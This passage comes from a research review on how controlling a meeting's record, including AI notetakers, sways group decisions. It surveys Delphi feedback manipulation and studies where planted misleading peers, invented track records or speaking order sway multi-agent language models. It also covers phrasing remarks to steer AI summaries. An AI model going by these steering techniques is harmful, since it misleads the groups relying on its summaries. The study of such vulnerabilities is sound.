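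The researchers supplied the written source in that experiment, and it presumably held the facts as members had first read them. A group's own summary is less dependable. Abele and colleagues describe an experiment in which Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that groups were more likely to include shared facts than private ones in written summaries of their discussions. Members also remembered the shared facts better afterwards. The summaries and the members' memories therefore had the same gaps, and checking one against the other would not have revealed what was missing.

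When Stewart and Stasser told members which of them was the expert on which part of the information, fewer private facts dropped out of the summary. The groups seem to have trusted an expert's recollection without needing a second person to confirm it. On the hiring panel, this might mean agreeing in advance that Sam is responsible for the references and Priya for the interviews, so that Ruth writes down what each of them reports even when nobody else can confirm it. The experiment varied the members' roles and measured the effect on the summary. It didn't vary who wrote the summary or test whether the summary would change a later reader's decision.

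Other studies use a verbatim record, so nobody has to decide what to include. In *Effects of public vs. private automated transcripts on multiparty communication*, Gao, Yamashita and colleagues (2014) studied conversations between native and non-native speakers of English. Software transcribed the conversation, and the transcript was public in one condition and private in the other. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the comparison needed for Ruth's case, between one person having a notebook and everyone being able to read it.

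Their subject was communication, so the comparison did not test power over a decision. A private transcript can reduce inequality by helping someone following a fast conversation in a second language catch up with fluent colleagues, but it might increase inequality if a fluent speaker could use it to quote the others' words back to them. An experiment on influence would have to vary both who receives the private transcript and whether it is private, and end with a decision.

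In the experiment reported in *Facilitating Global Team Meetings Between Language-Based Subgroups* (2022), team members with different native languages first talked in subgroups that shared a language and then met as a full team. Some subgroups exchanged machine-translated logs of their conversations before the team meeting. Participants in these subgroups found communication with the other subgroup clearer and more comfortable, whatever their native language, and considered its members more trustworthy.

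Trust increased for the people who appeared in the record, not for someone who controlled it. Reading how colleagues reached their views may make those views easier to accept. If so, Ruth could lose some of her special standing by circulating a full transcript, and Sam and Priya could gain some. However, the subgroups exchanged records, so neither held one that the other lacked, and ratings of a meeting do not measure who changed whose mind.

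### Retelling

Ruth can use her notes without showing them to anyone, for example by opening the final meeting with an account of the first two. In one line of work on collective memory, researchers have studied how such a retelling affects listeners. The experiments all follow the same three steps: participants study some material and recall it alone, then recall it together, then recall it alone again. Comparing each person's two solo attempts shows what the conversation added to their memory or changed in it.

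Cuc, Ozuru and colleagues (2006), in *On the Formation of Collective Memories*, used this procedure with stories and looked at groups in which one person, the "dominant narrator", did most of the telling. They wanted to know whether a dominant narrator helps bring recollections that only one member had at the start into the group's version, and whether this changes the other members' own memories. They argue that conversation doesn't inevitably give a group a common memory. Whether it does depends partly on the conditions for social contagion, the spread of one person's memory to another, and partly on the situation, including whether there is a narrator.

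This complicates the finding that groups neglect private facts. A private recollection may be much more likely to reach everyone if the person who holds it is also telling the story, since a narrator doesn't have to wait for a chance to add to someone else's account. Reading from minutes would make Ruth the narrator even if she didn't have a forceful personality. However, the narrators in the experiment relied only on memory, and their task was to remember a story, with no decision to influence.

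A narrator may also be someone the others regard as an expert, so listeners could be responding to either quality. *The role of narratorship and expertise in social remembering* (2009) separated the two. Members of groups of three or four studied slightly different versions of a curriculum vitae, then went through the same sequence of solitary, joint and solitary recall, followed by a recognition test. The researchers led each group to believe, falsely, that one member was an expert, and they also identified who had acted as narrator.

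Narrating and supposed expertise each contributed independently to false recollections, and narrating contributed more. On the hiring panel, suppose Sam's copy of an application gives a candidate six years of experience and Ruth's gives eight. If Ruth recounts the application to the group, Sam may later recall eight, even when he is alone and has no colleague to please. A correction that depends on his memory then becomes less likely.

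The evidence for the effect of the expert label is stronger than the evidence for the effect of narrating. The researchers decided who would be labelled an expert, so the label itself probably caused the effect. Narrators emerged from the conversation, and people who take over a conversation may also have clearer memories or a more confident manner, either of which could make them more persuasive. To isolate the effect of narrating, an experimenter would have to appoint the narrator at random.

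Ruth's colleagues might believe her because of what is in her notes, or simply because she has notes. An experimenter could separate these explanations with a deception like the false label of expertise, by giving one member a blank notebook that the others believe contains the minutes. Any influence the notebook still gave that member would come from the status of holding a record.

It is unclear how far effects on memory carry over to decisions. Among the executives, the number of remarks a person made was unrelated to how closely the group's ranking matched their own. But Abele and colleagues didn't measure who told the story of what happened, which is different from making many remarks. The executives had also ranked the candidates before the group met, so they had a definite opinion to defend. A panel returning after two weeks with only a general impression of each candidate may be easier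 to influence.

### Reporting the group's views back to it

In the experiments on retelling, the listeners had at least studied the material themselves. The Delphi method, a way of collecting expert opinion in which participants usually don't talk to each other, removes most of this protection. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes the usual version, in which a small monitor team sends a questionnaire to a larger group, summarizes the answers, and sends out a new questionnaire based on the results. The respondents see how the group answered and have at least one chance to revise their own answers, which are to some degree anonymous.

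The monitor team is almost a full record holder. It alone reads every answer, and it writes the summary and decides what the next round will ask. It differs from Ruth only in that it doesn't give an opinion of its own. Linstone and Turoff also describe a "real-time" version in which a computer compiles the results immediately. This removes much of the team's work, but somebody has to define the form of the communication in advance, whereas a human team can adjust it as answers come in.

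The book shows that people who worked with the method knew of the danger. A chapter by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer includes an experiment on the effect of feedback, and the book closes with Linstone's list of eight pitfalls, the last of which is deception.

Nelson (1977), in *The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements*, tested what a dishonest monitor team could achieve. Two groups of thirty United States Air Force officers, who were studying for a master's degree in business, answered the same thirty factual questions over several rounds. Nelson gave one group false statistics about its own answers to fifteen of the questions and gave the other group false statistics on the remaining fifteen, so for every question the group that was not misled could serve as a comparison.

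The officers moved towards the answers that Nelson wanted, with "a high degree of success" according to the thesis, and additional rounds made the manipulation more effective. The manipulation also affected how far the answers converged and how stable they were. A similar study with other officers asked about values instead of facts. This matters for committees because many have to decide what is most important as well as what is true. On a question of value, the false report could be checked only against the other members' real answers, because there is no answer key.

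Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, ran a comparable experiment online. Participants with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes, a task well within their ability, and then received an invented figure presented as the group's response. Most tended to move towards it, and again the effect grew stronger with further rounds.

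More rounds would let a coordinator who misreports the median move a panel's estimates further. Suppose that everyone on the panel honestly estimates 40, the coordinator reports a median of 70, and each person closes a third of the gap in every round. The estimates would be 50 after one false report, 57 after two and 61 after three. The coordinator might need to lie only once. After the first round the true median would be 50, and an honest report of it would give nobody a reason to return to 40. But if people are anchored to their starting views, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, they would drift back once the false reports stopped. Testing whether the effect lasts would require a single false report followed by several true ones.

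Tolon concludes that expertise in a subject isn't enough to make someone a good Delphi panellist, which seems a little hard on the participants. In a panel of thirty equally skilled people who make independent errors, the best combined answer gives each person's estimate only a thirtieth of the weight, so a sensible panellist *should* move a long way towards an accurately reported average. The participants' mistake was to trust the coordinator's report, which influenced them because they believed it described their colleagues' views. Their knowledge of mathematics couldn't help them detect that it was false.

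Participants' confidence did not indicate whether something had gone wrong. The manipulated officers in Nelson's study became less confident overall, regardless of their initial confidence, while the self-ratings in Tolon's experiment mostly rose from round to round. The officers moved towards the false figures even though they could have taken their growing doubt as a sign that the statistics were suspect.

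These experiments show most clearly that control over a record can change a group's conclusions without better evidence, because the experimenters varied what the record contained and deliberately reported false figures. But the conditions differed from those of a meeting. A Delphi panellist can't ask a colleague, "Did you really say 70?", whereas Sam, on the hiring panel, can object if Ruth misquotes him, provided he remembers what he said. In the experiments, an outsider with no vote and no known opinion also controlled the record. Colleagues who knew that Ruth favoured a candidate might be more suspicious of her summary than the officers were of Nelson's statistics.

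## Minute-takers and AI notetakers in real meetings

Minutes are shorter than the meeting, so somebody has to choose what to leave out. A minute-taker can therefore change a group's account of itself without inventing anything, whereas Nelson had to invent statistics to mislead his officers. Researchers have followed this process closely in a few real meetings. Their cases, and the commentary on AI notetakers, show how a record could give someone influence, but not how much.

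### How a remark became a decision

A researcher needs a recording of a meeting to check its minutes, but organisations that record their meetings have less need for minutes. Presidents Kennedy and Nixon secretly taped their advisers, so the White House had both recordings and minutes in the 1960s and early 1970s. In *Minutes of History*, Gibson (2022) compared the tapes of four National Security Council meetings with what officials wrote down.

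At one of them, on 25 October 1962, the council discussed the naval blockade of Cuba, where the Soviet Union had placed missiles. It had to decide whether to stop an East German passenger ship that was within reach of the navy, with about 1,500 people on board. Theodore Sorensen, a presidential aide, argued that stopping it would show resolve without directly challenging the Soviets. Kennedy admitted they would have to prove sooner or later that the blockade worked. But he was reluctant, because the United Nations was trying to mediate and the navy might sink the ship. His brother Robert, the attorney general, then set out a rambling plan that included letting the ship through. The president restated part of it, beginning with "if we followed" his brother's point.

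Bromley Smith, the council's executive secretary, was taking the minutes and didn't know about the tape recorder. He wrote that "the President decided that we should not stop the East German ship". It was the only decision in his minutes of the meeting, but nobody makes it on the tape. Smith also left out every argument for stopping the ship. Kennedy later let the ship through, but he had leaned that way throughout the discussion, so the outcome doesn't show that the minutes influenced him. Officials who hadn't attended were more likely to be misled, since they could have mistaken a restatement for an order.

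Smith's handwritten notes survive for another of the meetings, a discussion of Vietnam in October 1963. Everything in the notes reached the final minutes, so he must have made his omissions while people were talking. His notes also left out small words, which he had to supply afterwards:

| On the tape | In Smith's notes | In the final minutes |
|---|---|---|
| "we can all sign on to this paper" | "all sign on" | "We must all sign on" |
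| "we ought to appear to be pretty general agreement" | "agreement" | "we are agreed" |
| "he's not prepared to make any statement" | "Bell to say nothing" | "Bell should say nothing" |

Each change makes the council seem more decisive. Gibson suspects that a similarly abbreviated note made Kennedy's restatement look like a decision, though Smith may also have wanted the president to look resolute.

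Smith may have had less freedom than this suggests. On 23 October 1962, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and CIA head John McCone, both members of the group, each took minutes. They kept different details but recorded the same five decisions, even though President Kennedy had clearly approved only one. When the defence secretary asked for more surveillance photographs, for example, Kennedy doubted they were necessary and eventually said, "why don't we do this filming thing then anyway". Bundy and McCone both wrote that the flights had been approved. They seem to have shared an understanding that a proposal becomes a decision when the president goes along with it and nobody objects.

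McCone also listed an agreement to station a CIA representative with the military planners. It isn't audible on the tape, and Bundy didn't record it. The parties may have reached it quietly or outside the meeting, but listing it in the minutes gave it the same standing as the group's decisions, which benefited McCone's own agency.

*Meeting minutes as symbolic action* (McEachern, 1998) describes a case that comes closer to outsized influence. An administrator in a theatre organisation used the minutes of a board meeting to influence the board to vote to disband the organisation, and a vote followed. But an ethnographic study of one board can't establish how the members would have voted after reading more neutral minutes.

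### Writing in front of the group

Ruth's colleagues would have more control over her notes if they could watch her write them. *Balancing participation in writing meeting minutes online in video-mediated return-to-work negotiations* (2023) examines five Finnish meetings in which an employee, a manager and a physician planned the employee's return from sick leave. The physician or a nurse typed a memo during the meeting and showed it on a screen, in some cases only at the end. Finnish pension institutions routinely use these memos in their decisions, so the wording can affect the employee's income.

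In one meeting, the employee was a teacher who found noise stressful. The manager suggested spending breaks in a quiet classroom but left the choice to the teacher, who said that being outdoors was easier. Under the heading "Decisions", the physician typed that during breaks it would be good to go to a quiet space or outdoors. This entry included both suggestions but omitted the difference of opinion and the teacher's freedom to choose. Nobody objected, and the teacher, sitting beside the physician's desk, could see only part of the screen.

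When people did ask for corrections, they were apologetic. A human resources manager who saw that the memo gave the working week as 37 hours instead of 37.5 said "I think" before giving the right figure, and later laughed about having noticed. In another meeting, a manager asked to add "lightened" before "normal work". The change made clear that the employee would not be returning to full duties, but the manager called it nitpicking and kept justifying it after the physician had typed it in.

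People corrected only what they had particular authority to know, such as their own views or the terms of a contract. When the chair invited them to check the text, they mostly just agreed to it. A formal rule for approving minutes might therefore catch a wrong number but miss a wrong account of what the group decided, because no one has particular authority over that account. Such an error may also be hard to undo. *Formalizing organizational meaning* (1999) argues that formality limits a group's chances of renegotiating what it has agreed.

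### From speech to action items

An AI notetaker does the minute-taker's work in three steps. First, speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript, usually with the speakers' names. It may get a word wrong, miss one of two people talking at once, or attribute a remark to the wrong speaker. A language model then condenses the transcript into a summary, which leaves out most of what people said. Finally, the notetaker picks out action items, which means deciding whether a remark like Kennedy's about "this filming thing" commits anyone to anything. Errors carry over from one step to the next, so if the transcript attributes Priya's offer to do a task to Sam, the notes may assign the task to him.

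Checking the minutes requires the original recording, which the company may not keep. In *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of automatic minutes in automotive engineering, most of the 41 people asked said they would agree to recording if the company deleted the audio after processing it. Deletion protects staff against misuse of what they said, but it removes the best evidence of any errors in the minutes. People also may not look for errors unless prompted. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), which tested AI tools that kept a meeting's goals in view, six participants first accepted the AI-written goals as accurate and found discrepancies only when an interviewer questioned them further.

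Some errors are also hard for software to detect. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, give the example of a debate in which John supports spending more on doughnuts and Paul calls it a waste of money. A summary that swapped their positions scored 0.58 on a standard measure of word overlap, while a correct paraphrase scored 0.07. The researchers therefore scored how well a summary represented each speaker separately. They asked a language model to reconstruct a speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then measured how close the reconstruction was in meaning to the original speech.

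They applied this to 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates, which five language models had summarised. How well a summary represented a speaker depended on when that person spoke. The equation that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to the scores implies these values for ordinary summaries, where a higher score means a more faithful account:

| Model | Start of the debate | Middle | End |
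|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left many of the middle speakers out of their summaries entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order. It did help to have the model first summarise each speech under fixed headings, then combine the positions, arguments and so on, and then write the final summary. For Claude Sonnet 4, this changed the three scores to 0.38, 0.26 and 0.28, so early speakers lost some of their advantage while the others gained.

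Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse, even when the models worked from official English translations, though the translations may have lost something. Left-of-centre parties fared better than others, mainly because the summaries included more of what their members said. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect of speaking order was weakest in GPT-5, so current notetakers may be fairer. But parliamentarians take turns to give speeches, while people in ordinary meetings interrupt and leave sentences unfinished. The study varied how software wrote the record but did not test how the record affected readers' decisions.

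Summaries can also change the tone of what people said. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that AI summaries of life-story interviews made events sound more positive than they were for the people describing them, and underemphasized painful ones. If an AI notetaker did the same for a hiring panel, it could record a serious doubt about a candidate as a minor reservation.

A recording may also change what people are willing to say, although the evidence comes from other settings. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), on AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a meta-analysis in which people reported changing their behaviour in front of cameras, though less than in front of human observers. *I, Robot?* (2025) contains the diary of a researcher who used a speech aid that stored every word. The researcher began to avoid certain phrases, and once went back to an older app to complain about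 a neighbour. A human minute-taker can choose to leave out a sensitive remark. Kennedy told his advisers, off the record, that the blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and neither Bundy nor McCone wrote it down. If an automatic notetaker had been running, he might not have shared the thought with the group.

### Speaking to the notetaker

People can adapt to a notetaker by saying more as well as less. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) predict that some attendees will phrase their remarks for the software rather than for their colleagues. They call this "AI summarization optimization", after the search-engine optimization that website owners use to rise in search results. An attendee might say "the key outcome was" or "action item", because many tools organise their summaries under similar headings. Attendees might also keep statements short,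 repeat them, contrast what matters with what doesn't, and speak early or when the topic changes.

Evron and Schneier base this on research showing that language models give too much weight to certain positions and phrasings in a text. They don't measure whether anyone does it in meetings or whether it works there. The parliamentary results partly support them, since speaking early was a large advantage with Claude Sonnet 4. But speaking last was better with Phi-4, so an attendee would need to know which model was taking the notes.

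Rowe, in *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics*, replies that whoever wrote and circulated the notes always controlled the account of a meeting, and that people have always timed and worded their contributions strategically. Rowe thinks software automates this and makes it less visible and easier to repeat in every meeting. This fits some older evidence from Abele and colleagues, who found that executives favoured repeated facts in their written lists even though no notetaking software was involved.

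But if an AI notetaker replaced Ruth, she would no longer choose what to write. Some of that power would pass to whichever colleague was best at phrasing things for the software, or to whoever chose its headings and edited its draft. Her colleagues may also be less wary of an automatic summary than of one by Ruth because, as Evron and Schneier point out, people treat automatic summaries as impartial evidence.

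Researchers could easily test part of their prediction. They could take one transcript, reword a single speaker's remarks with the recommended phrases, and compare the summaries of the two versions. They could then give each summary to people who had missed the meeting and see whether the summaries led to different decisions.

### AI systems on company boards

A few companies have gone further and given an AI system a role on their boards. The International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, gave a system called Aiden Insight an observer's seat on its board. IHC (2024) describes it as a non-voting observer that analyses "decades of business data", financial information and market trends, but IHC doesn't mention past board papers. Kole (2024), in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, nonetheless calls it a board member, and notes that Deep Knowledge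 Ventures in Hong Kong appointed an AI member called Vital a decade earlier.

After a board meeting in late 2024, IHC (2024) published Aiden's recommendations, which included setting up a task force to collect unpaid debts and buying 1.8 billion dirhams' worth of the company's own shares. The chief executive said the system was "helping to shape" the company's financial path. However, the share purchase was part of a larger buyback, so Aiden may only have recommended what the board already intended to do. In its announcement, IHC doesn't identify any decision that would have been different without Aiden.

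SKAI, an AI system at Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, is a closer match to a record holder. According to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI is an independent board member with voting rights, and it analyses the board's decisions since 2008 along with other documents from the fund's history. The fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports that SKAI was elected on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven board meetings held in the rest of that year. The board decides by simple majority. The fund doesn't report how SKAI voted or attribute any decision to it.

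At the end of 2025 the board had seven human members besides SKAI, so SKAI's vote could settle a matter only if the people were almost evenly divided. Its access to the archive may matter more than its vote. According to the election dates the fund lists, none of the human directors joined before July 2020, so SKAI can draw on about twelve years of decisions from before any of them served. They can presumably ask for the old papers, but that takes longer than asking SKAI what an earlier board decided and why. If they rely on its answers without reading the papers, they will be in the same position as the officials who read Smith's minutes.

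## Experiments on which members sway AI agents

SKAI may influence the people on its board, but nobody can rerun a board meeting to find out. Groups made up only of AI agents are easier to study because researchers can replay the same discussion many times and change one thing. Most of these experiments measure conformity, in which an agent moves its answer toward other members' answer because they gave it.

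### The standard conformity test

In the standard test, an agent answers a question alone, then answers it again after seeing what other agents said, and researchers count how often its answer changes. The design comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people compared the lengths of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapts it into BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions for AI agents. In each group of seven agents, six give scripted answers and the agent under test answers last.

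The conformity rate is the share of the questions a model got right alone that it then got wrong in the group. When all six peers gave a wrong answer, the rate was 9.2% for Llama3.1-70B, 24.4% for GPT-4o and 95.3% for Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model.

Weng and colleagues also gave the groups a history of five earlier rounds, again with scripted answers, and never told the agent which answers had been right. Llama3-70B's rate was 14.7% without a history and 44.4% when the peers had been right in the earlier rounds but were wrong in the last one. It was 69.9% when the peers had been wrong earlier but were right in the last round. With that same history, it fell to 32.6% when only three of the six peers gave the right answer.

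In this version of the test, the majority was correct, and the model went wrong by rejecting its answer. The fall from 69.9% to 32.6% therefore means that the model showed less distrust of peers with a bad history when fewer of them agreed, not that it yielded less to a smaller majority.

The model used the history, a simple record, to judge its peers. With one earlier round instead of five, the rate was 33.9% for peers who had been right and about 62% for those who had been wrong. Anyone who chose which earlier rounds an agent sees could therefore change how much it trusts a peer. The experiment varied the record's contents, but no member of the group controlled them.

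### Fitting in and taking sides

An agent may change its answer because its peers seem to know more, which psychologists call informational conformity, or because the situation rewards agreement, which they call normative conformity. The two are hard to tell apart when a question has a right answer, so Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question that has none, whether a meeting of 20 should display a banana or an apple in the room. They gave the model a private preference for one fruit, showed it the opinions of peers who preferred the other, and asked it to vote. They ran each version 120 times.

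With four peers, four of the six models switched more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. Five switched more often if the prompt also said that the vote would affect a later evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the evaluation. Telling the models that their peers had already seen the room, and so knew its wall colour and lighting, also increased switching in five of the six. Both kinds of conformity therefore seem to occur, and a reader can't distinguish them using a transcript that shows only the votes.

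The models' preference for a fruit came only from a sentence in the prompt, so they might defend a conclusion they had reached themselves more firmly. Still, a named ballot is a kind of record, and the agents voted differently when their names were attached. A transcript with names could therefore show more agreement than the same agents would express anonymously. Bito and colleagues also gave models an invented history in which peers had endorsed a particular speaker, and they suggest that such cues could steer some models toward a chosen member. A record holder who can write the history could insert these cues.

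The identity of the peers matters too. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models the wrong answers of seven unanimous peers on nine kinds of task. They labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or of another one. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or simply "Group Blue" and "Group Green". In some versions one ally broke ranks and gave the correct answer. These are the average rates at which models dropped their own answer for the majority's wrong one:

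| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% | – | – |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Colour labels reduced conformity to outsiders the most, to 4.2%. Because the colours were unrelated to accuracy, this is unusually clear evidence that some influence was out of proportion to accuracy. Human majorities were an exception among outsiders, since conformity to them was 11.8%, not reliably different from the rate without labels.

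In Asch's experiments, one correct ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, an ally from the other group increased conformity when the model's own group was wrong. A dissenting view in the minutes might therefore backfire if the minutes show that it came from outside the team. But when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering, conformity without group labels halved to 6.7% and most of the effects of group identity disappeared. Agents that already reason before they answer may be less sensitive to group labels.

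### Speaking first

If early speakers shape what everyone says afterwards, a transcript gives them an advantage no matter who controls it. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested this with groups of one stronger and two weaker agents. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the majority's last answer became the group's. The researchers ran ten pairings of models on 798 questions and changed only whether the stronger agent spoke before or after the two weaker ones.

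The researchers measured influence on the questions where the stronger agent and the weaker agents had disagreed when answering alone and the group ended up with one of their answers. The group chose the stronger agent's answer on 79.8% of these questions when that agent spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Speaking first doubled the weaker agents' influence, from about 20% to 41%, although their ability had not changed. The group's accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger agent first and 66.4% with it last.

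An agent that speaks last faces two earlier speakers who may already agree with each other, so being outnumbered, as well as speaking order, could explain some of the difference in this comparison. Putting the stronger agent between the weaker ones would help to separate the two effects.

When Xu and colleagues prompted the last speaker, which was the stronger agent, to be less agreeable, its influence rose to 68.4% and the group's accuracy rose to 68.1%. When they also made the weaker agents more agreeable, the stronger agent's influence rose to 71.4% but accuracy fell to 67.2%, so even a group's most accurate member can have too much influence. The weaker agents evidently helped, since the stronger agent was right only 62.3% of the time on its own.

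Speaking first doesn't always give an agent an advantage. In *CalBench* (2026), agents negotiate meeting times while trying to keep their calendars private. Their excess cost, or how much worse off they were than under the best possible schedule, averaged 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for the rest. If first speakers had steered the group toward their own preferred slots, their excess cost should have been lower. However, the score measures who benefited, and an agent can influence a decision without benefiting from it.

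A written record also has an order, which may differ from the order of speaking. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which agents wrote their views independently, and the researchers then changed the order of those views in the text the agents read. Views placed later had more influence. A member who compiles the record might therefore help a colleague's view by putting it near the end, even if speaking late in the meeting would have hurt it.

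### Length and expertise

Some members sway an agent because of how they write. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, a representative agent read the opinions of five peers before deciding. The researchers instructed one peer to defend a wrong answer and lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about social stereotypes, the longer argument reduced the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 7B representative by three or four percentage points. Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten points when the question's text contained the answer, but almost nothing when it did not.

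Longer arguments also contain more reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that length alone persuades. Xu and colleagues found that prompting agents to be extraverted made them write longer justifications but didn't consistently make them more influential. Prompting for agreeableness changed agents' influence without systematically changing the length of their justifications. This suggests that influence depends more on what agents write than on how much they write.

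Skill at arguing has a clearer effect. Qwen2.5 7B had to decide whether a request called for an outside tool, with three of its five peers arguing for the wrong answer. Its accuracy was 46% when those three peers used the same model and 28% when they used Qwen2.5 14B. The 14B peers were not labeled as more capable, so the 7B model must have responded to the arguments themselves.

Batra and colleagues tested the effect of labels directly by describing the peer behind a message as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how many times more likely the peer's answer became relative to the agent's own, converted from their logarithmic measure.

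| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From member of the public to professor | 1.1 times | 1.0 times | 2.2 times |
| From poor to strong track record | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 6.7 times |

All three models gave a professor with a poor track record less weight than a peer with no description. This is sensible if the record is accurate, but the models had no way to check it. In a real group, the record would probably come from notes of earlier meetings. The member who keeps those notes could raise or lower a colleague's influence by misrepresenting that colleague's record, even if the notes quoted every argument accurately.

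### A hub that everyone reports to

A member can also gain influence from the group's structure. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge whether 448 claims from a fact-checking website were true or false. In one arrangement, six agents sent their answers to a hub, whose answer became the group's. The hub did not weigh the reports freely. A formula combined them:

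s = [αp₀y₀ + (1 − α)Σpⱼyⱼ] / [αp₀ + (1 − α)Σpⱼ].

Here y is 1 if an agent judges the claim false and 0 if it judges it true, p is the agent's stated confidence, and the subscript 0 marks the hub. The group calls the claim false if s is at least 0.5. The setting α controls how much the hub relies on itself, and 0.75 usually worked best. With α at 0.75 and all seven agents equally confident, the hub's view gets a third of the weight and each of the others gets a ninth. The hub's view then prevails if two of the other six agents share it. With equal weights, it would need three.

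The hub's quality mattered more than the other agents' quality. In groups that mixed two models, half of the reporting agents used the hub's model and half used the other. Accuracy was 82% with GPT-4o as the hub and 77% with the weaker GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 hub agreed with 81% of the answers from other GPT-3.5 agents but 69% of those from GPT-4o agents, even though the GPT-4o agents were right more often.

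Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward the hub's own model. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so they would often agree even if the hub ignored every report. A fairer test would show the hub the same report under different model names. The design also gives the hub its power, since only the hub's answer could become the group's.

### The agent that reads everyone and decides

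A final decision maker seems to have all the influence, because the group's answer is whatever that agent says. Yet its answer may depend almost entirely on what it reads. In the representative-agent experiments, the researchers varied how many of the five peers argued for a chosen wrong answer. They used two kinds of question, among others: hard science and mathematics problems, and questions about people of different ethnicities for which the text gave too little information, so that the right answer was "unknown". The representative's accuracy fell as follows:

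| Misleading peers | GPT-4o, ethnicity | o4-mini, ethnicity | GPT-4o, science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 54% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 99% | 99% | 48% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | 41% |
| 4 | 47% | 55% | 29% |
| 5 | 24% | 28% | 20% |

Alone, GPT-4o answered 98% of the ethnicity questions correctly and 47% of the science and mathematics questions. Five honest peers therefore helped it with the hard problems, while five misleading peers led it to answer incorrectly when it could have answered correctly alone. Misleading peers also swayed OpenAI's o4-mini, even though it reasons before it answers. Both models are well behind current ones, so the percentages may be out of date.

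The instructions explain part of the collapse. The researchers told the representative to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and in some versions of the prompt they also told it to synthesize the agents' input into one conclusion. A representative that follows a majority of three is arguably doing its job. It also had no reason to suspect that anyone was lying, and following the majority usually helps when peers are honest. The experiment shows how much peers can sway a representative told to rely on their responses, but one told to check their claims might do better.

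A decision maker's own instructions can influence it as much as its peers do. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The resident, radiologist and other specialists stated the evidence once, and the researchers replayed these statements word for word in every run. They changed only the prompts given to the chair, who made the decision, and the deputy, who advised the chair.

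Without a prescribed style, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. An autocratic chair did so in 93%, a consultative one in 52% and an avoidant one in 2%. The styles mainly affected the timing of surgery. The avoidant chair usually ordered more tests first, but still planned to operate in 88% of its decisions, and the other chairs planned to operate in all of theirs. Prompts that described only the chair's personality, with no rules of conduct, had weaker effects in the same direction. With these prompts, the autocratic chair chose immediate surgery in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%.

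One patient was a 75-year-old man with worsening balance, a compressed spinal cord and a possible build-up of fluid in the brain. Over three runs, the chair without a style chose surgery, treatment without surgery and more tests once each. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors also began with that operation, but his walking kept getting worse and they later had to drain the fluid.

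The autocratic chair also left 72% of the neurologist's warning signs unaddressed, compared with 50% for the chair without a style. The software gave the chair a separate list of the signs most relevant to the decision, while the less serious ones appeared only in the transcript. The two chairs did not differ reliably on the listed signs, and even the autocratic one acted on 76% of them. A short list may keep an impatient reader from overlooking important facts, which would give power to whoever writes it. But importance alone could explain the difference between listed and unlisted signs, because the experiment never moved the same warning from the transcript to the list.

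The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's. Facing an autocratic chair, the deputy raised an average of 1.0 objections per run instead of 3.4, so the chair's style may have worked partly by changing what the deputy said. The published treatments were also one team's choices, not necessarily the correct ones. The chair's influence was clearly large, but the experiment can't establish how much of it was outsized.

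An agent that decides for the group can be both its most powerful member and the most easily swayed. The surgical chair reached different decisions from the same evidence, and the representative changed its answers as its peers changed theirs. If Ruth chaired the hiring panel and relied on Sam's summary, she would cast the deciding vote, but his summary might determine how she voted.

The hub and the representative fit the definition of a record holder in one respect, because each had read reports that the other agents had not seen. But the researchers never compared them with an equally powerful agent whose peers could also read everything. In the surgical department, everyone who spoke after the initial reports could read the full transcript. These experiments varied what the last reader saw or how it behaved, so they can't separate the power to decide from the power of holding the record.

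### Finding what changed an agent's mind

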